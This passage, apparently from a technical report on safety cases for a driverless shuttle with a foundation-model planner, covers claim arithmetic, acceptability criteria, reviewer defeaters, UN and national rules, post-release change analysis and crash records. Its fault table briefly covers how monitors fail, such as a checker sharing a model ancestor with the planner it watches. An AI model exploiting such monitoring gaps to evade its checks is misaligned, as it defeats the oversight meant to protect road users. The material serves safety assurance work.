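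Putting the claims side by side also exposes a mistake in the arithmetic. Claims 1.2 and 1.3 together allow 100 serious injuries per billion hours, which is the whole limit. The checker does not recognise hand signals, so missed officers add 10. If one unnecessary stop in 100,000 seriously injures someone, claim 1.5 adds another 10, and claim 1.6 adds 10 more. The total is 130, so the top claim could be false even if all the claims under it were true. The categories overlap a little, but the developers don't know by how much, so the safe remedy is to cut the allowance for claims 1.2 and 1.3 to 70. The planner may then propose a dangerous trajectory only once in about 14,000 hours, and showing that it meets this limit takes 43,000 hours instead of 30,000.

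True sub-claims can also support a false conclusion when they rely on a wrong assumption about another party's work. MISRA warns that parties may make such assumptions, and that no single organisation is responsible for checking them across road transport. For example, the shuttle's developers may assume that the city will announce every officer, while the city assumes that the shuttle can see them. The case should state the developers' assumption as context and include the city's written agreement to it.

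If the shuttle later accepts spoken requests, the developers can add the two argument patterns from Yu and colleagues under claim 1.

### Kinds of claim and kinds of evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a vocabulary for checking whether evidence suits a claim. It distinguishes assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based claims, and names seven families of evidence: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal, model-based, and operational data. The categories may overlap.

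For the shuttle, "the planner stops for officers" is most naturally read as a claim about capability, which only trials can support. "No passenger can send text to the planner" is a constraint, and a wiring diagram is better evidence for it than any number of trials. A reviewer should be suspicious of a constraint supported only by trials, such as "the assistant never steers, because it never did in testing".

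Sorting the shuttle's evidence this way shows that the developers have trials, expert ratings, a formula for safe distances and driving logs, but no mechanistic evidence, meaning evidence about how the network arrives at a trajectory. Without it, they can argue only from the uniforms they tested, and cannot claim that the planner has learned what an officer is and will therefore stop for one in a new uniform. Lee and colleagues illustrate their method with a government system for evaluating tenders, so its value for vehicles is still untested.

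### Four meanings of "acceptable"

The limit of 100 serious injuries needs a justification of its own, and engineers use at least four criteria to provide one. Suppose car drivers on the same streets cause 300 serious injuries per billion hours, while the city's bus drivers, who are trained and drive more slowly, cause 80. The criteria then disagree about a shuttle that causes exactly 100:

| Criterion | Question | Answer for the shuttle |
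|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Does it cause less harm than human drivers? | Yes, compared with car drivers |
| At least as good as the present system | Is it as safe as the service it replaces? | No, if it replaces the buses |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Would any further measure be worth its cost? | Depends on which measures remain |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Would society judge the remaining risk unacceptable? | Depends on who judges, and on what causes the injuries |

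Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted the positive risk balance in 2017. The criterion is intuitive, but the result depends on which drivers the developer chooses for comparison. Comparing the shuttle with all drivers, including drunk ones, sets a much easier test than comparing it with sober professionals. Lee and colleagues point out that AI developers often use a baseline that nobody has formally certified, which makes "no worse than the baseline" a weak basis for a safety case.

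The second criterion, from French railways, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. It suits the shuttle because the bus line has its own accident records. But if the existing service is very safe, the criterion can rule out a new one that would reduce injuries across the city by drawing people out of their cars.

"As low as reasonably practicable" comes from British law, under which an operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a shuttle drives about 5,000 hours a year, and an extra radar would prevent 20 serious injuries per billion hours, or 0.0001 a year on that shuttle. If the radar costs €2,000 a year, each injury prevented costs €20 million, which most regulators would consider disproportionate. If driving more slowly past schools has the same effect and costs €20 a year, each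 injury prevented costs €200,000, and the developers should do it even if the shuttle already meets every numerical limit.

The vehicle standards use the absence of unreasonable risk as their safety criterion. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk by reference to "valid societal moral concepts", without a numerical threshold. In the United States, the phrase is part of the statutory definition of motor vehicle safety, and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) notes that the authorities mostly decide what it means during defect investigations. A developer may therefore learn only after release that a risk was unreasonable.

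Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon safety engineer who has long worked on UL 4600, considers this criterion too weak for driverless vehicles. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), he and the law professor William Widen argue that the standards' definitions focus on reducing risk from identified hazards and assume a human supervises the vehicle. A driverless vehicle also has to enforce its own operating limits and respect legal and ethical constraints, and a low overall risk does not guarantee that it does.

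Suppose wheelchair users suffer 5 of the 300 serious injuries with car drivers and 15 of the 100 with the shuttle. The shuttle reduces total serious injuries by two thirds but triples the risk to wheelchair users. Or suppose the shuttle sometimes passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. This doesn't change the injury rate, but a human who drove like that would lose their licence.

The phrase "societal moral concepts" in the existing definition already covers both cases, but a developer who has reduced "unreasonable" to 100 injuries per billion hours will not notice either problem. Koopman's objection is therefore strongest against the way developers apply the criterion. The shuttle's developers can answer it by adding to the context of the top claim two constraints that must hold however good the other numbers are: no group of road users may face more risk than it does today, and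 no known violation of a traffic rule that protects people may remain uncorrected.

Every criterion leaves the developer with the problem of proving that the vehicle meets it. Wagner and Carlan accept that nobody can demonstrate a positive risk balance with high confidence before release, because the accident data does not exist yet. They propose a "positive trust balance", in which the decision to release rests on testing, rigorous engineering, a good safety culture and feedback from operation. This accurately reflects what developers can know at that point. It also makes the top claim a forecast, so the safety case should specify what evidence would lead the operator to withdraw the shuttle.

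### How a reviewer attacks the case

Under UL 4600, a safety case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". A tidy diagram does not guarantee this. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that GSN shows how an argument is structured but offers little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. Reviewers therefore look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Claim 1.4, that the planner stops for officers, could face all three:

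- Against the claim: a recording shows the planner driving past an officer in a yellow raincoat.
- Against the evidence: 400 of the 3,000 encounters were also in the distillation data.
- Against the step: all 3,000 encounters are genuine and new, but the same 30 officers appear in them.

The recording disproves the claim at least for raincoats, so the developers must improve the planner or restrict the claim. They can replace the 400 contaminated encounters with new ones. They also have to recruit new officers, because more encounters with the same 30 would not help. If the developers cannot answer a defeater, they should leave it in the case, where whoever approves the shuttle can see it.

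A reviewer also needs reasons to believe each step of the argument. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins et al., 2011) proposes that developers keep these reasons out of the main argument and attach a separate confidence argument to each step. For example, the confidence argument for the link between claim 1.4 and its test report might contain three points: the testers used the quantised planner on the vehicle's computer, track tests matched the simulator, and people who had not trained the planner chose the officers. This keeps the main argument short and lets the reviewer turn to the confidence argument where the risk is greatest.

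In 2017, NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined a dozen proposed methods for giving each step of an argument a confidence score and calculating a total. They found that these methods could produce implausible results. The 95% in the shuttle's tests differs from such scores because it covers only chance in the sample of encounters.

UL 4600 requires an independent assessment of the finished case. The assessor may work for the developer, as long as nobody responsible for the product can overrule their findings. An employee may understand the system better than an outsider but has more to lose by objecting. For a driverless shuttle, an outside assessor is worth the cost. The standard also gives developers long lists of matters to consider, which help an assessor notice what the case leaves out.

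### Faults to look for in a foundation model's case

An assessor who learned the trade on conventional software may not know where a case for a foundation model tends to fail. These faults are worth checking one by one:

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Evidence about a different model | The test report names the teacher, an unquantised copy or another number format |
| Inherited strength | A provider's benchmark score directly supports a claim about driving |
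| Contaminated test | The planner does much better on public recordings than on new ones from the routes |
| Lost ability | The driving score rose after fine-tuning, but nobody measured rare objects again |
| Unlisted ability | Trajectories change when only the writing in the scene changes |
| Explanation used as proof | The case cites the model's reasoning, but altering the reasoning barely moves the trajectory |
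| Shared ancestor | The planner, its monitor and the tool that graded its tests come from one model family |
| Dependence on one prompt | An adviser's score falls when testers reword the prompt |
| Silent update | A supplier can change a hosted model, and the case records no fixed version |

Lee and colleagues list the last fault among the reasons older methods fail for AI. The shuttle avoids this fault because its planner is a file on the vehicle, but an operator who used a hosted model to advise remote staff would still face it.

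The diagram doesn't show most of these faults. To find a shared ancestor, for example, the assessor has to ask for the origin of every model the developers used, including those that labelled images. The assessor should also personally run a few of the comparisons, such as the red light behind a blank van and behind a printed one, because the developers may not have thought to run them.

### The case against safety cases

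Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, objects to the safety-case approach itself. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to prove a system safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. A more elaborate argument can make this confirmation bias worse. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis. She also found little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents.

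The standard example is the Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 with all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that its safety case suffered from a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for over 30 years. When the contractor presented the work as finished, about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified. The independent adviser endorsed the case without properly checking it. Independent assessment therefore does not protect against an assumption that the assessor shares with the developers. The shuttle's developers could make the same assumption after a year of driving without an injury, although those 100,000 hours would be almost no evidence that the shuttle meets a limit of 100 injuries per billion hours.

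Defenders reply that Nimrod shows the harm done by a bad safety case. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have operators write them. He also suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage people from using them to seek reassurance. Defenders also point out that recording defeaters forces developers to look for contrary evidence, and that fixed rules cannot keep up with a technology that changes every few months.

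Defenders of safety cases are right that the alternatives are no better proven, and no complete set of fixed rules exists for a driverless vehicle with a learned planner. Leveson's objection about evidence is still valid, and Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede it. The shuttle's operator could use her remedy alongside a safety case by paying a second team to write the opposite case, starting from the claim "Release 1 will seriously injure someone in its first year", and publishing both. If the second team finds nothing the developers had not already recorded, the original case deserves more trust.

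### What the UN rules ask for

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. The rules come in two texts with much the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, including EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides what to adopt. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview, describes the regulation as binding on countries that apply it and the template as non-binding.

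Regulation 185 has not entered into force, although UN News expected the rules to do so in about a month. According to an official notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. It could therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

Both texts require a manufacturer to run an audited safety management system and submit a safety case containing claims, arguments and evidence. The vehicle must be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that its simulator is credible. According to another law firm's analysis, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the authority reviews the case and can demand demonstrations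 or more tests. Foretellix, which helped draft the regulation and sells tools for this purpose, adds that manufacturers must show how much of the ODD their tests covered and justify the target they set.

The rules contain few numbers. Sidley quotes the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and notes that the draft set no quantitative performance limits. This leaves room for new technology, but each authority must decide what a competent and careful driver would do. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), an entry on a website that indexes the UN's papers, Britain proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply this standard, for example by modelling a reference driver or describing the expected behaviour. The shuttle could therefore pass in one country by braking as early as a model driver and fail in another that expects it to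 slow down before the hazard appears. Because countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals, a manufacturer has an incentive to seek approval from the authority that interprets the standard most leniently.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain also pointed out in September 2026 that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching assessment rule, and that some assessment rules have no matching requirement. A manufacturer can meet every assessment rule and still have no evidence for a requirement, so the shuttle's developers should trace their claims to the requirements themselves.

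### China, Britain and the United States

China is writing a mandatory standard. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that, according to the country's industry ministry, the standard will build on the global text and add more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4. Li Jun, a professor at Tsinghua University, gives July 2027 as the planned date in Sina Auto's *中国工程院院士李骏：自动驾驶安全进入Safety Case时代* (2026). Li says companies will have to explain why the vehicle is safe in its ODD, present their arguments and data, and state the assumptions behind them and the risk that remains. The open claims in the shuttle's outline would only partly explain the remaining risk, because the developers cannot put a number on two of the four.

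Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State decides whether to authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally. The Act requires a statement of safety principles, designed so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and make Britain's roads safer overall. A vehicle could meet the first aim and still worsen road safety, for instance by blocking ambulances. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and a service with no one in charge on board needs a licensed operator. The government said in 2025 that it would implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

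In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, intervenes afterwards through investigations and recalls. No federal rule requires a safety case. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries in the global agreement are expected to start a process for adopting the text, and to give written reasons if they cannot. Sidley thinks the United States is very unlikely to adopt it, partly because federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, and "free from unreasonable risk" is neither. NHTSA is instead preparing voluntary guidance, with a possible chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would expand the agency's authority and replace state rules with a federal framework.

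Consumer Reports supports safety cases but warns that, without independent evaluation, they would become "unreviewed self-attestations". What developers have to prove depends on whether an assessor can refuse approval. Under self-certification, the shuttle's developers could write down all four open claims, judge them acceptable and start the service, as long as the vehicle met existing standards and state law allowed it.

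### The European dispute over Tesla

Having a powerful assessor does not settle who should decide. EU law allows one country's authority to approve technology that existing rules do not cover. The approval at first applies only in that country, and the European Commission and the member states then decide on wider use. By the end of April 2026, the Netherlands had approved Tesla's supervised driving system, and an EU committee was about to consider it for the whole Union.

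The European Transport Safety Council, a campaigning organisation, objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors could permit hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on one national decision. In late June, after a crash in the United States, the council wrote to EU transport ministers about gaps in oversight.

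The procedure has a sound purpose, because without it nobody in Europe could use a new technology until the regulation covering it was finished. The council's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because a national authority can examine confidential evidence that critics never see, and the public then has to trust the authority instead of the argument. Regulation 185 does not cover Tesla's system, which a driver supervises, but it would cover the shuttle. The shuttle's operator could avoid much of the same dispute by publishing the outline, the open claims and the unanswered defeaters while keeping the design secret.

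### General-purpose models in the approval rules

None of the UN provisions described here singles out general-purpose models. The provisions prescribe no particular technology, and the group that will revise them has a mandate to stay technology-neutral. A shuttle with a distilled foundation model therefore has to meet the same requirements as one with hand-written rules. This is fair as far as results on the road are concerned, but it doesn't help an assessor deal with contaminated tests or models with shared ancestors.

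GlobalAutoRegs' *AI: Proposal to establish an informal working group* states that approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* says the resulting group has a draft reference document and has asked for time until June 2027 to deliver it.

In October 2026, Japan proposed a discussion of end-to-end systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, Japan is concerned that the systems' decisions are hard to interpret, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. Japan wants to identify the issues before considering specific requirements. This is the closest the UN work comes to covering the shuttle's planner, but it concerns how a model is arranged in the vehicle, not where it came from. An end-to-end model that a company trained from scratch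 on its own recordings would raise all of Japan's concerns even though it had no unknown pretraining data.

The Netherlands suggested a different route, an audited management system for AI that would cover data, model development, testing and changes. Authorities would not have to devise a test for every kind of model, and manufacturers would not have to seek new approval for each update. For the shuttle, such an audit could confirm that the developers keep a record of every model's origin, which would strengthen the confidence arguments. All 3,000 encounters would still be needed, because the audit could not show that the planner stops for officers.

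Britain has also raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, as authorities already do with lamps and tyres. A supplier could then have its model assessed once for several vehicles. The British paper warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear, and it suggests that validation should still take place in the vehicle. The group revising the rules has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. An authority that receives the shuttle's case before then will have to find the foundation model's faults using rules that do not mention such faults.

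## Keeping the case valid after release

Suppose the shuttle's developers have closed their four open claims, the authority has approved Release 1, and the 20 shuttles have carried passengers for a year. The safety case still describes the vehicle and the city as they were before that year. Since then, the police have changed their uniforms, the developers have collected recordings they want to train on, and the provider has replaced the general-purpose model from which the developers distilled the planner. Any of these changes can make a claim false, and the new uniforms can do so even if the shuttle stays the same.

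### Change impact analysis

Developers use change impact analysis to find out which parts of a safety case a change affects. For the shuttle, they would:

1. Describe the change exactly, including what stays the same.
2. Find every item of evidence and context that depends on the changed part.
3. Follow the links from that evidence up to the claims it supports, and mark those claims as doubtful.
4. Decide whether each item still holds, needs recalculating from stored data or calls for a new test.
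5. Look for hazards that the change creates and that no existing claim covers.
6. Add up the risk for the top claim again.

Engineers traditionally work out by hand how a system change affects the safety case evidence, according to *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014), which proposes software to highlight some of the effects. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to the emergency braking of a factory vehicle. It tags the parts of the argument and expresses each piece of evidence as a number or a logical formula, so that engineers can search for evidence that a change has made invalid.

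For the shuttle, the tags on the 3,000 staged encounters would include the planner version, the number format, the cameras and the police uniform. When the uniform changes, searching the tags for the old one finds these encounters and the tests of the monitor's police detector. Claims 1.4 (the planner stops for officers) and 2.1 (the shuttle recognises that it has left its operational design domain) therefore both lose support.

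A search finds only the links that somebody recorded. It would have revealed the cause of Waymo's school bus violations only if an engineer had noted that the older feature relied on the prediction method. The developers should therefore repeat a fixed set of whole-vehicle tests after every update, even if the update looks small.

### Three updates to the shuttle

The developers consider three updates: a new threshold in the checker, another round of fine-tuning on the past year's recordings, and a planner distilled from the provider's new base model.

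| Claim | New checker threshold | Renewed fine-tuning | New base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Hazardous behaviours are known | Stands | Review the causes | Search for causes again |
| 1.2 Dangerous proposals are rare | Stands | Rerun | Rerun |
| 1.3 The checker seldom misses one | Recalculate from stored errors | Rerun with the new planner's errors | Rerun with the new planner's errors |
| 1.4 The planner stops for officers | Stands | Rerun with new scenes | Rerun with new scenes |
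| 1.5 Unnecessary stops are rare | Recalculate from stored drives | Rerun | Rerun |
| 1.6 Unlisted situations cause little harm | Recheck | Rerun | Rerun |
| 2.1 The shuttle recognises ODD exits | Stands | Stands | Check for shared ancestors |
| 2.2 It can reach a stopping place | Recheck | Stands | Stands |
| 2.3 and 3 Fleet stops and monitoring | Stands | Stands | Stands |

The checker currently rejects any trajectory that would bring the shuttle within 1 metre of a pedestrian, and the developers want to reduce this to 0.8 metres to avoid false alarms. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) separates changes to AI components from changes to conventional ones, and assumes that ordinary procedures are adequate for conventional components. The checker is conventional, so the developers can test the new threshold on stored trajectories in an afternoon. Suppose unnecessary stops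 fall by half, but the checker now misses two dangerous trajectories in 1,000 instead of one. Fewer stops prevent 5 serious injuries per billion hours, while the extra misses add 70. The top claim allows a total of 100 serious injuries per billion hours, so the developers have to reject the update.

Fine-tuning the planner again changes its parameters throughout, and the new planner may lack abilities the old one had. The structure of the safety argument stays the same. *The missing link* (2021), which concerns perception components, points out that the claims and test datasets depend on the task, so developers only have to recalculate the component's performance after retraining. The shuttle's developers can likewise reuse their test procedures, but they need new scenes if they trained on the old ones.

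Claim 1.3 is easy to overlook here because the checker hasn't changed. But the developers measured the checker's miss rate on the old planner's errors, and the new planner may make its errors in scenes where the lidar is weak, so the measured rate may no longer hold.

The provider's new base model does not affect the shuttles already on the road, because their planner is a file stored on board. The developers can keep using this planner, and can also keep fine-tuning the old base model if they saved a copy. If they switch to the new model, they have to repeat every test of the planner and reopen the search for causes of hazards. The new model may read more languages, so they would need to test more slogans. It may have been trained on public recordings that they use as tests, or share its origins with the model that labelled the police detector's training images. It may also need larger images,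 which would change the inputs in the role statement. The ODD, the limit on injuries and the hazards stay the same, because the developers defined them for the vehicle.

### Carrying mileage over to a new version

Claim 1.2 requires 43,000 hours of driving without a dangerous proposal, which takes the fleet about five months. If every update reset the count to zero, a fix for a known fault would also have to wait five months, and passengers would be exposed to the fault in the meantime. This is the best argument for counting hours driven before an update.

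Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases when it compares its cars with human drivers. It argues that splitting the data would weaken the statistics, and that researchers who study automatic emergency braking often combine systems from several manufacturers. Many of the miles are also recent. Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 271.3 million by June 2026, so more than a third of the total came from those six months.

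In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman calculated that Waymo would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average American driver. That estimate is out of date because Waymo then gave about 50,000 paid rides a week and has since grown far beyond that. Koopman also objects that such calculations assume software updates never create a new defect, which he says is unrealistic, and that objection still holds.

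A new version's failures include those it inherited and those the update introduced. Miles driven by earlier versions can put a limit only on the rate of inherited failures. Counting each old mile as a quarter of a new one does not solve this, because the discount does not measure how many failures are new. Waymo's pooling of miles across versions is therefore a reasonable way to estimate how its service has affected road safety so far, but it cannot show that the next release is safe. Waymo agrees and says it evaluates each new configuration separately before release.

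Recordings of the old planner's driving are more useful than its mileage alone. Suppose the shuttles recorded all 100,000 hours of their first year, and the old planner made no dangerous proposal in that time. The developers can replay the recordings through the new planner and examine only the moments when its trajectory differs enough to matter. At ten trajectories a second, the planner produces 3.6 billion. If a light round of fine-tuning materially changes one in 10 million, people have 360 cases to review. If none is dangerous, the rule of three puts the rate of dangerous proposals below one in 33,000 hours, well within the limit of one in 14,000.

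A new base model might change one trajectory in 1,000. That would leave 3.6 million cases, far too many to review by hand, so the developers would have to restart the count.

Another limitation of replay is that it only shows how the new planner responds to scenes that the old planner drove into. A planner that keeps further to the left will meet different scenes, so the developers still need some supervised driving after a small update, though much less than 43,000 hours.

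### Safety performance indicators

Even a thoroughly tested release can perform worse than its safety case claims. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the case. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) explains that developers assign SPIs to claims to check whether the underlying assumptions hold. "Complaints per month" is a poor indicator for the shuttle because a rise could have many causes, so the operator would not know which claim to doubt.

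The shuttle's operator might use these three:

| Indicator | What the case assumes | Threshold | What a breach puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous proposals that the checker rejected and reviewers confirmed | At most 1 in 14,000 hours | 5 in a quarter | Claim 1.2, about the planner |
| Emergency stops that reviewers judge unnecessary | At most 1 in 1,000 hours | 15 in a month | Claim 1.5, about the checker |
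| Encounters with people directing traffic | 1 in 1,000 hours | 35 in a quarter | The failure limit in claim 1.4 |

The thresholds allow for chance. The fleet drives 25,000 hours a quarter, so a planner exactly at its limit makes 1.75 dangerous proposals a quarter on average, and makes five or more in only 3% of quarters. Five in one quarter are therefore strong evidence that claim 1.2 is false.

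The third indicator can reveal a problem before the shuttle makes a mistake. If the city starts posting officers at every school, the planner can perform as well as before and still cause more injuries than the case permits.

Staying below a threshold proves much less than exceeding it. A planner with twice the permitted rate of dangerous proposals would hit the threshold of five in only about 27% of quarters, so it could easily run for six months without reaching it. The operator should investigate every dangerous proposal without waiting for the fifth.

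The first indicator also counts only the errors that the checker catches, so it can stay misleadingly at zero when both components miss an error. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) proposes "meta-SPIs", which monitor whether the indicators themselves perform as expected. The operator could have people review 100 random hours of driving each month and count the dangerous proposals that the indicator missed.

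### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the largest record of driverless operation. It reports that, through June 2026, its vehicles had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The last figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. For a count of three, the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8, so the upper end is still about 85% below the human figure.

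The reduction varies by type of crash. These are the crashes with reported injuries:

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

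Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, which probably explains much of the front-to-rear figure, since a carefully driven car can still be hit from behind.

The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it towards the districts where its cars drive most. For the broad injury category, it also adds the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. The method follows *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025).

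*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a similar result using a different method. The researchers read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. The data are too sparse to support firm conclusions about rarer crashes. For cyclists, the ratio was 1.19, but with only three crashes the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69.

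How safe a vehicle appears depends heavily on the human benchmark used for comparison. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense city centre, while Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. Waymo's figure fits its routes better but depends on more assumptions. Both benchmarks include drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating such a benchmark does not make a vehicle "safe".

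Empty cars also lower the injury figures, since nobody on board can be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes of driverless vehicles from all operators with crashes of human-driven vehicles. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. When only driverless vehicles with people inside were counted, the share rose to 44%, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap. These percentages don't measure how often the vehicles crash. Waymo replies that its airbag figures show a similar reduction, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

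Other critics dispute the conclusion more broadly. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) treats the question as open and sees better ways to prevent fatal crashes. A report on New York claimed that robotaxis could cause more deaths and serious injuries than the hired cars they would replace, but Miller (2026) calls that claim wrong. Waymo says that no public data allow a proper comparison with taxis or ride-hailing drivers. In Waymo's favour, Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that human drivers' mistakes seemed to have caused the overwhelming majority.

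The evidence for fewer injuries is strong, but it does not show whether deaths are also lower. Waymo publishes no separate fatality comparison because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths and the system does not change over those miles.

### US investigations into Tesla

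For Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the public evidence consists largely of individual incidents. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.88 million cars after reports of cars running red lights or entering oncoming lanes (Sina, *288万辆特斯拉被调查*, 2026). The agency was then examining 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries (Xinhua, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*). In six of the crashes, a car entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. A similar investigation began in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility.

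These reports are good evidence that the system can keep driving when it has to stop. They do not show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many red lights the cars obeyed or how many errors drivers corrected without reporting them.

Keeping the case valid also requires determining whether the driver or the software was in control during a crash. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 that was reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NHTSA added the crash to nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes since 2016. Federal investigators later found that the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed, which suggests that the software was not to blame (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*,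 2026).

In July 2026, NHTSA closed a 2022 investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing the low hazard it had found (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). The closure does not mean the cars never braked without reason.

The newest inquiry concerns Tesla's Cybercab, a driverless vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla put a few into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA began examining how Tesla had certified them, according to its notice *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The audit covers whether the vehicle meets the federal equipment standards, so even a favourable result would not show that its software drives safely.

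### A fleet's record and the model inside it

A crash record describes a whole service, which in Waymo's case includes lidar, maps, the validation layer, remote assistants and the choice of streets. It therefore reveals little about the driving model alone. Suppose one fleet's model makes a dangerous proposal once in 10,000 hours and its validation layer misses one in 100 of these proposals, while another fleet's model makes one every 100 hours and its validation layer misses one in 10,000. Both fleets let a dangerous trajectory through once in a million hours. If a carmaker bought the second model and paired it with the first validation layer, a dangerous trajectory would get through once every 10,000 hours.

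To judge the model, an outsider would need to know how often the checker rejects each version's trajectories. Waymo publishes crashes and miles, and those miles combine different system designs. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes a gradual move from many specialised models to fewer, larger foundation models. The pooled record is therefore better evidence that Waymo screens its releases well than that any particular foundation model drives well.

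Crash statistics also leave out harm that doesn't involve a collision. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Such delays rarely appear in the data that Waymo has to report, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026). If the San Francisco power cut happened again, the stalled cars would also be missing from that data if they hit nobody.

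### Reporting duties after release

Most American crash data on automated driving comes from NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes in which an automated system, including Level 2 driver assistance, was in use within 30 seconds of impact. At first, operators of driverless vehicles had to report any physical contact. Since June 2025, the order has set minimum property damage levels closer to those for police reports. A manufacturer that identifies a safety defect must also notify NHTSA within five working days, which starts a recall.

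The order does not require companies to report mileage, so researchers can calculate crash rates only for companies that volunteer it. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage reports by month and location, to mark one main record per crash, and to distinguish remote operators who steer from those who only advise.

The UN regulation, which is not yet in force, makes in-service monitoring part of the manufacturer's safety management. The manufacturer must report serious occurrences to the approval authority and submit periodic reports on how its vehicles perform. China's planned standard will probably contain similar duties because it builds on the global text, but their details are still unsettled.

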